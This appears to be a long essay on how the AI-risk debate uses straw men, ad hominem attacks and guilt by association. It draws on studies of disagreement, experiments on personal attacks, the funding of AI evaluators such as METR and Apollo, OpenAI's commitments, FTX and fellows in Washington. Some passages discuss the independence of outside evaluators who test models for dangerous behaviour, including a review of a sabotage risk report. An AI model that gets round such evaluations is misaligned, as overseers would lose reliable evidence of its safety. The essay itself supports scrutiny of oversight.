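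Some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's defenders understated his proposal to use military force, if necessary, to stop large AI training runs. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one summarized it as "international treaties with teeth". Another commenter objected that the phrase left out the attacks on countries "whether or not they sign up to the treaty". The summary was easier to defend than the actual proposal. A more careful defense compared the plan with the ban on biological weapons, under which a country that openly built them might face force even if it had never joined.

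One commenter in the same discussion thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99 percent, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who, like the commenter, put it below 20 percent. This criticism addresses the central disagreement without distorting the article, because it accepts what Yudkowsky wrote and disputes the probability behind it. People who belonged to no camp could also respond to the argument. Another commenter sent the article to four friends with no connection to the field. One thought it sensible to slow AI drastically because experts took the danger seriously, while another supported safeguards but found the piece overwrought.

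Within days, reporters raised the article at a White House press briefing. Most people who wanted AI regulation had never proposed airstrikes, and the pause letter didn't mention them. Someone who uses the airstrikes to dismiss mandatory testing is attacking a weak man (a real but unrepresentative version of the opposing view), even if every quotation is exact.

### Jezos and the biological substrate

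Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, and *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis reports that several users responded by asking what it was. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) answered that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They began with the physical claim that matter tends to organize itself to capture more energy, and they described life, intelligence and capitalism as products of that tendency. They argued that regulators can't predict such a complex system and should let markets adapt freely to new technology.

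They then wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the movement had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life and intelligence. In other words, a mind is worth preserving whether it runs on brain cells or silicon. In the surrounding lines, they said that parts of the movement, including Jezos, considered themselves post-humanists because consciousness would have to move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars. They described the aim as maintaining "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence". They also dismissed the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, arguing that evolution would favor the conscious ones.

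Mowshowitz took a much darker view in December 2023, after *Forbes* had revealed Jezos's identity. He wrote in a heading that Jezos advocated actions that Jezos himself thought would probably kill everyone, and added in the text that Jezos believed this would be good. Yudkowsky doubted there was anything to debate, since he and Jezos seemed to agree about what would happen and disagree only about whether it was terrible.

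Some commenters on the essay quoted the notes back at Mowshowitz. One wrote that Jezos had been falsely accused of not caring about consciousness. Another passed on a friend's view that e/acc assumes "alignment by default". The argument is that if markets steer technology toward what people value, faster progress won't end in extermination, because that would destroy so much value. On that reading, Jezos and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would happen, the one thing Yudkowsky thought they agreed on.

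Part of the caricature was fair. Jezos and bayeslord gave no special weight to the survival of the human species. They called it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path, and compared such views to the old belief that the Earth was the center of the universe. They also proposed nothing that would protect people if more capable machines came to compete with them for resources, and relied on what they called "faith" in the process. Anyone who wants humans to exist in a thousand years has reason to object. But being indifferent to what minds are made of is different from wanting people to die, and the notes don't predict that AI will kill everyone. Mowshowitz was also judging things Jezos had said elsewhere under the pseudonym, so the charge may be true of him, though the notes alone don't establish it.

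In both cases, opponents portrayed the writer as wanting something he was only prepared to accept. Yudkowsky accepted a risk of nuclear war, and critics wrote that he wanted nuclear strikes. Jezos accepted that machines might be humanity's heirs, and critics wrote that he was content for AI to kill everyone.

Mike Solana, a writer sympathetic to e/acc, also reduced the accelerationist position to a version that was easier to defend, calling it "just a funny, technologically progressive meme". Mowshowitz replied that memes don't write manifestos or treat everyone who disagrees as an enemy.

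Mowshowitz was also open, up to a point, about the weak man problem. He reported surveys suggesting that only about 15 percent of people who used the e/acc label endorsed the extreme position, and he urged the others to state their own views under another name. But he also argued that calling oneself e/acc meant identifying with a strawman position, a standard that would make everyone who worries about AI answer for the airstrikes.

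### What people disagree about

A caricature of a whole debate implies that the other side has bad values or can't reason. In *Why They Disagree* (September 29, 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tested a similar claim by breaking down what people on both sides had said. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives, from its start in April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them. They found 1,943 conclusions, including 209 about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

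They sorted premises into five types. For each type, the table below gives an example from the existential-risk debate, based on the positions of Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also shows the type's share of root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. The last column shows the share expected if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often it came up.

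| Type of premise | Example | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant would block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks spam | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 11.1% | 16.6% |
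| Definitional | Permanent control of a superintelligence amounts to a perpetual motion machine | 4.1% | 5.5% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AI systems could contain a disaster. People can hold either side's main view without being fanatics or fools. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, while optimists most often argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

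Removing the caricatures from the debate over existential risk would leave most of the conflict in place. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and asked whether one person could consistently hold both. In 82 percent of pairs, one person could not. The figure was 37 percent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for its effect on human relationships, where the two sides were often talking about different things.

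These results come from a single podcast, whose host chose the guests. Most of the guests are used to arguing in technical terms, and the mix of disagreements might be different among legislators or campaigners. The thousands of pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, though the researchers allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error. Values are most likely to be missing from the results, because speakers left about 42 percent of their evaluative premises unstated and the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers found no invented content in 200 of the extracted arguments, which is more reassuring about what guests said aloud than about what they took for granted. Yudkowsky and Jezos have both been guests, and Yudkowsky saw their disagreement as one about values, though their case may be unusual.

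In any case, the paper's warning seems sensible that disagreements now based on forecasts and causal claims could harden into conflicts of identity, which are much harder to settle with evidence.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closest to testing whether structured argument helps. In spring 2023, the institute brought together 22 people. Half were AI specialists who were worried about the technology, and half were skeptics, most of them "superforecasters" with unusually good records of predicting world events. They spent an average of about 31 hours reading, forecasting and discussing, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds.

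| Group | Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | about 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | about 0.1% | 0.12% |

Koçak and colleagues fairly describe the result as "little convergence". The organizers expected that even one of the best short-term questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap. They also found that the gap didn't seem to come from a failure to understand the other side's arguments, which suggests that people can stop caricaturing each other and still disagree by a factor of more than 100.

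The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. For the next thousand years, counting large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40. The labels "doomer" and "optimist" poorly describe groups whose medians are ten points apart. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because there were only 22 participants, the forecasts date from early 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since.

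### Safety and ethics researchers

People find it easier to caricature a group they never work with. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among about 102,000 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, rather than between the two.

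The overall in-camp share of 83.1 percent seems either to leave out authors who work in both fields or to assign them to a side. Among the authors studied, 51 percent had published work that touched on both fields, which is hard to reconcile with two sealed camps. The study also gives in-camp shares of 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, which produce exactly 83.1 percent overall if every collaboration counted is between authors whom the study placed on one side or the other.

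Other measures point the same way, but more weakly. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five steps through shared co-authors, against 21.5 percent if the labels had been random. The top 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the camps, not far above the 52.9 percent that random labels gave. Researchers may also write separately because they have different skills, without thinking badly of each other.

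People in AI ethics who complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms often question the motives behind it. Gebru, for example, described the extinction narrative as a diversion by the same people who had put money into AI companies. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) separated the complaint from any particular critic and wrote it as numbered premises. One premise is that talk of existential risk leads to more hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the rise. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry.

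One of the co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, but the premises are written out, so readers can check them without relying on anyone's good faith. An argument attributed to nobody in particular can turn into a hollow man, so Swoboda and colleagues tied each argument to published statements, including a *Nature* editorial. They also found careless wording on both sides. Joy Buolamwini, in criticizing the focus on existential risk, moved between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them, while Yoshua Bengio used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. A critic who picks the least defensible of those meanings can produce a straw man without intending to.

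## What attacks on a speaker do, and when they are relevant

A critic who attacks the speaker, unlike one who caricatures the argument, doesn't have to mention the argument at all. Psychologists have tested whether such attacks change people's beliefs about the claim or only their opinion of the speaker, and the results depend a good deal on the kind of attack.

### Six attacks on a scientist

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, one with 439 American college students and the other with 199 adults from an online panel. Participants read scientific claims that were either invented or obscure, so that nobody would start with a firm opinion. One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each claim came from a named "Dr.", and half of the 12 claims used in the analysis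 included an extra sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. Participants were told to judge whether each claim was true, whatever they thought of the researcher, and rated it from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose).

The table shows how far each attack moved the average rating toward opposition, compared with the same claim on its own. Cohen's *d*, in brackets, is that shift divided by the standard deviation, and 0.5 counts as a medium effect.

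| What the extra sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial tie to a company that gained from the finding | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
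| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

Alleging a conflict of interest hurt the claim about as much as criticizing the evidence did, while alleging weak credentials or a reputation for sloppiness had no detectable effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than any purely personal attack. They explain the result by arguing that listeners care more about a scientist's honesty than ability. They also suggest that one serious attack removes most of the listeners' trust, which would explain why adding an accusation of fraud to an attack on the data did no further damage.

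Faking data in an earlier paper did at least as much damage as faking data for the claim in question, though only the latter removes the evidence for the claim. This looks like a mistake by participants, who seem to have judged the scientist dishonest without considering whether the fraud affected that evidence.

These results may not apply to the AI dispute, because participants had no stake in foot powder and many people who follow AI have already picked a side. The study also presented the attacks as fact, with no reply from the scientist, and participants answered immediately. "No difference" means only that the researchers couldn't detect one. Among the adults, past misconduct moved ratings about 60 percent further than a flawed study did, but the gap was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants also couldn't check whether either the alleged flaw or the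 alleged bribe-like tie was real.

### Hypocrisy, insults and politics

A charge of hypocrisy can damage a message too. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, varied what Americans learned about a climate expert's own energy use. A large carbon footprint sharply lowered the expert's credibility and people's intentions to save energy, and reduced support for the policies the expert recommended. The harm to credibility was much smaller if the expert had since cut the footprint. A scientist's flights may be evidence of whether the scientist believes the advice and finds it practical, though they are not evidence about how carbon dioxide behaves. Executives who warn about AI while building it face the same charge.

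The climate dispute has also lasted long enough for researchers to count the attacks. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, trained a computer model to sort two decades of claims from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs. Attacks on climate scientists' integrity were common, and challenges to climate policy increased over time. The count does not show how many readers the attacks persuaded.

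Plain insults seem to reduce trust in the speaker more than belief in the claim. In *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*, Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder showed 1,246 German internet users two social media posts by fictitious scientists. Half also saw abusive comments, including a question about which fake university the scientist had attended. The abuse lowered trust in the scientists from 3.65 to 3.39 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.32), and the drop was larger among people who already resented academic elites. It did not reduce trust in scientists generally or change how far people accepted one scientist's claim that rising CO2 threatens human nutrition.

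That claim appeared later in the questionnaire, away from the comments, so they may have had less effect on it. The researchers also dropped 1,645 people who failed an attention check, more than they kept, and careless readers might react differently. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that doubts about a scientist's competence barely affect how people judge the claim.

Scientists can also lose credibility by showing their politics, even when no opponent attacks them. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that 44 percent of about 98,000 American academics on Twitter took a side on at least one of five contested issues between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7 percent of other American users. They also asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academic profiles.

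| Profile | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Much of the penalty came from people of the opposing party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and Republican ones lower, while Republicans generally preferred moderate Republicans. An opponent who ties an AI researcher to a party may therefore shrink the researcher's audience on one side without addressing the research. However, Alabrese and colleagues tested scientists' own posts, not accusations.

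### When a personal fact bears on a claim

These experiments don't show that the audience was wrong to react. Someone who can't test a claim about foot powder has good reason to care who paid the scientist. The fallacy is using a personal fact where it is irrelevant, or concluding too much from it.

*Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes two dialogues from an earlier experiment. In the first, a divorce lawyer predicts a long sentence for a defendant and adds that lawyers know these things, and a friend replies that divorce law isn't criminal law. The reply is fair because the lawyer offered expertise as the reason to believe the prediction. In the second, a museum curator calls a renovated building safe, and a journalist objects that curators know about art, not safety. The curator never claimed expertise, so theorists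 class the objection as a disguised personal attack. Participants found such attacks neither reasonable nor unreasonable. They may have been right, since without an inspection report the assurance rests on the curator's word, even if the curator doesn't claim expertise.

The philosopher Douglas Walton thought attacks on a speaker could be legitimate and wrote questions for judging them. When a claim rests on an expert's opinion, he asked whether the speaker is trustworthy and a credible expert in the right field, what exactly the speaker asserted, what evidence supports the opinion, and whether other experts agree. For a personal attack, he asked whether the allegation is well supported, whether character matters in that kind of discussion, and whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker's word deserves less weight.

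In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) considered how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, how qualified people judge each expert's competence, each expert's interests and biases, and each one's track record. Competence, interests and track record are facts about the person. Goldman also warned that agreement among experts adds little when they are not independent of one another.

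Walton's and Goldman's questions suggest a three-part test. A fact about the speaker bears on a claim if the listener must take some of the claim on the speaker's word and the fact makes it more likely that the speaker would say the same thing even if it were false. The critic may then conclude only that the speaker's word deserves less weight.

A made-up example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose an AI model has a 50 percent chance of being safe. An independent evaluator calls 90 percent of safe models safe, but also 20 percent of unsafe ones. A favorable report from this evaluator raises the chance that the model is safe to 82 percent. An evaluator with a stake in the company calls 95 percent of safe models safe, and 40 percent of unsafe ones, so its favorable report raises the chance only to 70 percent. The conflict of interest makes the report weaker evidence of safety, but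 a critic who treats it as evidence of danger is mistaken. An unfavorable report is more convincing from the conflicted evaluator than from the independent one, because it leaves a 92 percent chance that the model is unsafe, compared with 89 percent.

Conflicts of interest have measurable effects in medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that studies sponsored by a manufacturer were about 27 percent more likely than others to report favorable results on whether a drug or device worked. That justifies giving sponsored studies less weight, but not ignoring them.

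Applied to common statements about AI, the test gives different answers for each.

| Statement | What an outsider can check | Personal facts that matter |
|---|---|---|
| A system with almost any goal may seek control as a means to it | The whole argument | Hardly any |
| Our tests found no sign of dangerous behavior | The published methods, but often not the raw results | Who paid, who could block publication, past accuracy |
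| The chance of catastrophe is 25 percent | The reasons, but not the exact number | Forecasting record, and what the speaker gains from a high or low number |
| We will stop if a model crosses this threshold | Almost nothing until it happens | Record of keeping promises, and who can overrule the speaker |

By the same test, claims about Jacob Coxon's motives for resigning would be relevant to anything Coxon reported from private knowledge, but not to arguments that readers could follow for themselves.

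The table separates testimony from argument too cleanly. Most voters and legislators can't follow a technical argument even when it is public, so they rely on someone who can. A sound argument can also mislead by omission, and a speaker with a motive is more likely to leave things out. Even someone who has checked every step therefore has some reason to ask about the speaker's interests, although reading the best opponent will usually uncover any omission faster.

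### Who pays the evaluators

Few people outside an AI company can examine its internal models, so the public has to rely on what the company or an evaluator says about them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers ran 68 percent of these evaluations themselves, and some of the outside evaluators had funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the outside field as a small number of specialists, such as METR and Apollo Research, plus a few government agencies. Because listeners have to take so much on trust, it is fair to ask about a speaker's funding and personal ties.

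The tie that critics mention most is Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky that January, without announcing it, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky has said publicly that Amodei holds significant equity in the company. He also co-founded Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder of AI safety work, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He left it before joining Anthropic.

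Investment is a more direct tie than marriage. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, announced in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Tallinn has been the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that runs widely used AI benchmarks, depends heavily on grants from Coefficient Giving. Its *Funders* page lists grants from Coefficient Giving that add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total is roughly 96 percent of the donations for which the page gives an amount. Epoch AI has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests some of its funds in AI and chip stocks. It seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

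METR, which tests advanced AI agents, has stricter rules. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. An earlier fundraising note by Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, seems to describe a looser rule, which allowed some gifts from lab staff but none from senior decision-makers, and kept the total under half of METR's funding. The ban on employee donations doesn't cover early investors, and METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, and donors whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund advises. METR also uses large amounts of the companies' models for free.

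Such ties can matter even if nobody is dishonest. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, examines what happens when the charity of an AI company's workforce becomes the main support of the groups meant to oversee the company. The question is practical because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity. If groups whose conclusions suit the donors keep growing while others struggle, the field will drift toward those conclusions without anyone ordering it. Goldman's point about independence also applies, since five evaluators with the same funder don't provide five independent judgments. Williams concluded more broadly, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (November 2026), that the movement had grown too close to AI companies.

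On the other side, people have shown that the ties exist but not that they changed a result. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* collected many of them but reported no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. Its figures also need checking, because it gives $336 million both as the funder's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

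Critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. Accelerationists tend to say that effective altruist money rewards evaluators for exaggerating danger, while others say it rewards them for going easy on Anthropic. Leicht adds in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results can help a company's publicity, because a dangerous model sounds like a capable one. When a tie could bias an evaluator in either direction, readers have reason to be less certain of the findings, but they can't infer from the tie whether the truth is better or worse than the report.

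Looking at the terms on which evaluators work is more useful. In an appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact sensitive material and, while the two were still piloting the process, could veto the whole review. Anthropic blacked out five passages in its published report. METR had read them and judged that they had little influence on its conclusions. Outsiders have to trust METR on that, but much of its criticism doesn't depend on trust. For example, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey in which none of 16 people thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered otherwise and changed their answers after a follow-up, which might have put pressure on them.

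Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They had no right to approve the published report, but they could redact non-public information and withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relations with the companies and that this affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. A commenter below the report wrote that METR had refrained from unflattering claims to protect its relationships, which omits both conditions and makes the admission more damaging. But the commenter was right that an evaluator with no legal right of access depends on the company more than the company depends on it.

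Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. Apollo therefore depends more on customers and less on donors than METR does. If effective altruist funding and company funding both disqualified an evaluator, hardly anyone outside government would be left, so critics need to say which arrangement they would prefer.

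### The character of a chief executive

A promise depends on trust more than almost any other statement. When a chief executive promises to hold back a dangerous model, outsiders have no argument to check, but they can ask whether the executive has kept earlier promises, what the company would lose by keeping this one, and who could enforce it.

A person's character matters more when they control more. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't remove him. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days. When a chief executive can outlast a board, the company's voluntary commitments depend largely on that person, so the testimony about Altman's truthfulness in *Musk v. OpenAI* was relevant.

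OpenAI's exit agreements are probably the best example of such scrutiny doing good. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents containing similar terms. OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise. Reporters had asked what Altman himself knew, and the result was that people with inside knowledge of safety practices became freer to talk about them, which gives lawmakers better evidence.

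A record of broken promises is also relevant in Goldman's sense. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superhuman AI. According to press reports in 2024, the team, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, never received close to that share. A regulator who knows this has a reason to write such a commitment into law or to require proof that the company has met it.

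Some regulators already examine character routinely. British financial regulators assess whether the people who run banks are "fit and proper", which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. The test applies to whoever holds the post, and officials must apply published criteria. It would meet the standard that a policy should apply generally, unlike a campaign against one executive.

The case against relying on character goes back at least to David Hume, who advised in 1741 that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave. On this view, lawmakers should write rules that work even under a bad chief executive, so that they don't have to judge which ones are bad. Altman's successor would face the same investors and the same race with competitors. If the public blames one person, it may lose interest once that person leaves, even if the company behaves as before.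 Rivals also have the best access to damaging stories and the strongest reasons to spread them, so the executives who get the most scrutiny may be the ones with the most enemies.

Hume's advice is useful for drafting a law, but lawmakers first have to notice that one is needed. Few people would have thought of protecting former AI employees' equity if nobody had looked into how OpenAI treated its own. Scrutiny helps policy more when it uncovers an unchecked power than when it leads only to a judgment of someone's personality. Legislators would rarely learn of such a power from an executive's drug use or love life.

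### What disclosure rules can and cannot do

Disclosure lets people learn of a conflict of interest before an opponent exposes it. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* states that a conflict, or the appearance of one, doesn't imply wrongdoing. MIT requires researchers to disclose financial interests so that the university can decide whether to manage or eliminate a conflict. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that AI evaluators similarly report who they are, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results.

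Disclosing a financial tie late can do more damage than the tie itself. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and about OpenAI's access to many of the problems. The problems were deliberately kept secret, so readers could not check whether that access had affected a score.

Disclosure to an employer helps outsiders less than public disclosure does. Open Philanthropy required each grant investigator to keep a list, updated at least yearly, of family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. Its lawyers could then require the investigator to tell other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. This is a serious policy, and a grantmaker close to Karnofsky might well have had to list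 him. But the lists went to the lawyers, so the public can't tell whether the policy worked in a particular case. The policy's examples also concern ties to grantees and suppliers, while the usual worry about Anthropic is less direct and involves grants to groups that evaluate the company.

People may not know how much to discount advice when a conflict of interest is disclosed. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Disclosing this made their advice more biased, apparently because they felt the warning gave them license to exaggerate, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. This seems to conflict with the finding by Barnes and colleagues that a conflict of interest is as damaging as bad evidence. But participants in that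 study heard about the conflict as an accusation, and the experiment had no right answer that could show whether they discounted the claims too much. People may underreact to routine disclosures but overreact to exposés, which would reconcile the findings.

Changing who picks and pays the evaluator can do more. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully and the factories then cut their pollution, without anyone needing to know whether a particular auditor was honest.

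AI law has made only part of this change. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. This makes a voluntary arrangement mandatory, so a company can no longer quietly drop out. But the developer still hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

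## How effective altruists and accelerationists came to stand for whole policies, 2022 to 2025

Guilt by association can reach people who have no conflict of interest. It starts with a real link, such as a donation, a former job or a shared label. When something discredits one of the people linked, critics extend the blame to everyone connected with that person, and then to policies, so that a rule about testing AI models looks suspect because of who supports it. Each extension is harder to justify, because people join a movement for different reasons and support a policy for an even wider range of reasons.

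Effective altruists went through the whole sequence between 2022 and 2025, and accelerationists through parts of it.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist. He often told journalists that he had gone into finance because of "earning to give", the idea that people can do good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the pay. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that one of his funds had awarded $160 million in grants by September 2022, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement, advised the fund and had tried to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

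FTX collapsed that November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* that he had stolen more than $8 billion from customers and spent some of it on political donations to both parties.

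Critics had good reason to doubt how well the movement's leaders judged their donors. According to Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill had earlier courted Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency founder whom American prosecutors charged in 2020. They could also fairly ask whether the movement's ideas had contributed to the fraud. MacAskill answered that anyone involved in fraud had abandoned its principles, and cited his own published warnings against causing harm for the sake of a greater good. But Dustin Moskovitz, another of the movement's largest donors, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged the behavior or supplied an excuse for it, and that either was bad.

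Even if Moskovitz was right, the fraud is weak evidence about other effective altruists. Suppose joining the movement doubled a person's chance of committing a serious fraud, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Then 998 of every thousand members would still never commit one. Critics were also selective about which links mattered. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had accepted the first part of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation, and a startup had won $10 million for work on a COVID-19 vaccine. Few people concluded that investigative journalism or vaccines were fraudulent. The scandal probably hurt AI safety's reputation more because fewer people already had an opinion of the field.

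Most Americans never connected effective altruism with AI policy. Rethink Priorities, a research group with its own ties to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 percent knew what effective altruism was. Among respondents who met a stricter test of knowledge, those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from the rest. The FTX scandal may have lowered their opinion, or some of them may have first heard of the movement through it.

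The damage was greater among insiders than among the public. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 roundup of surveys, reported that more than 30 percent of effective altruists who responded had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership. It also relayed claims, without data to confirm them, that people working in policy were unusually alarmed. If those claims are right, the scandal hurt the movement most among the few thousand people who write, fund and lobby for AI rules.

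### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, while Bankman-Fried was on trial, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the findings. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

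These links were real, and they mattered because congressional staff brief their bosses and draft bills, mostly out of public view, and voters have an interest in knowing who pays them. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, replied that it took no policy positions and that the host offices directed the fellows' work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the institute, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to the institute told the newspaper that some fellows had published essays against both apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation.

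Neither report established that a fellow had changed a law. The Examiner's closest example was Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. The newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and Banks's office did not respond.

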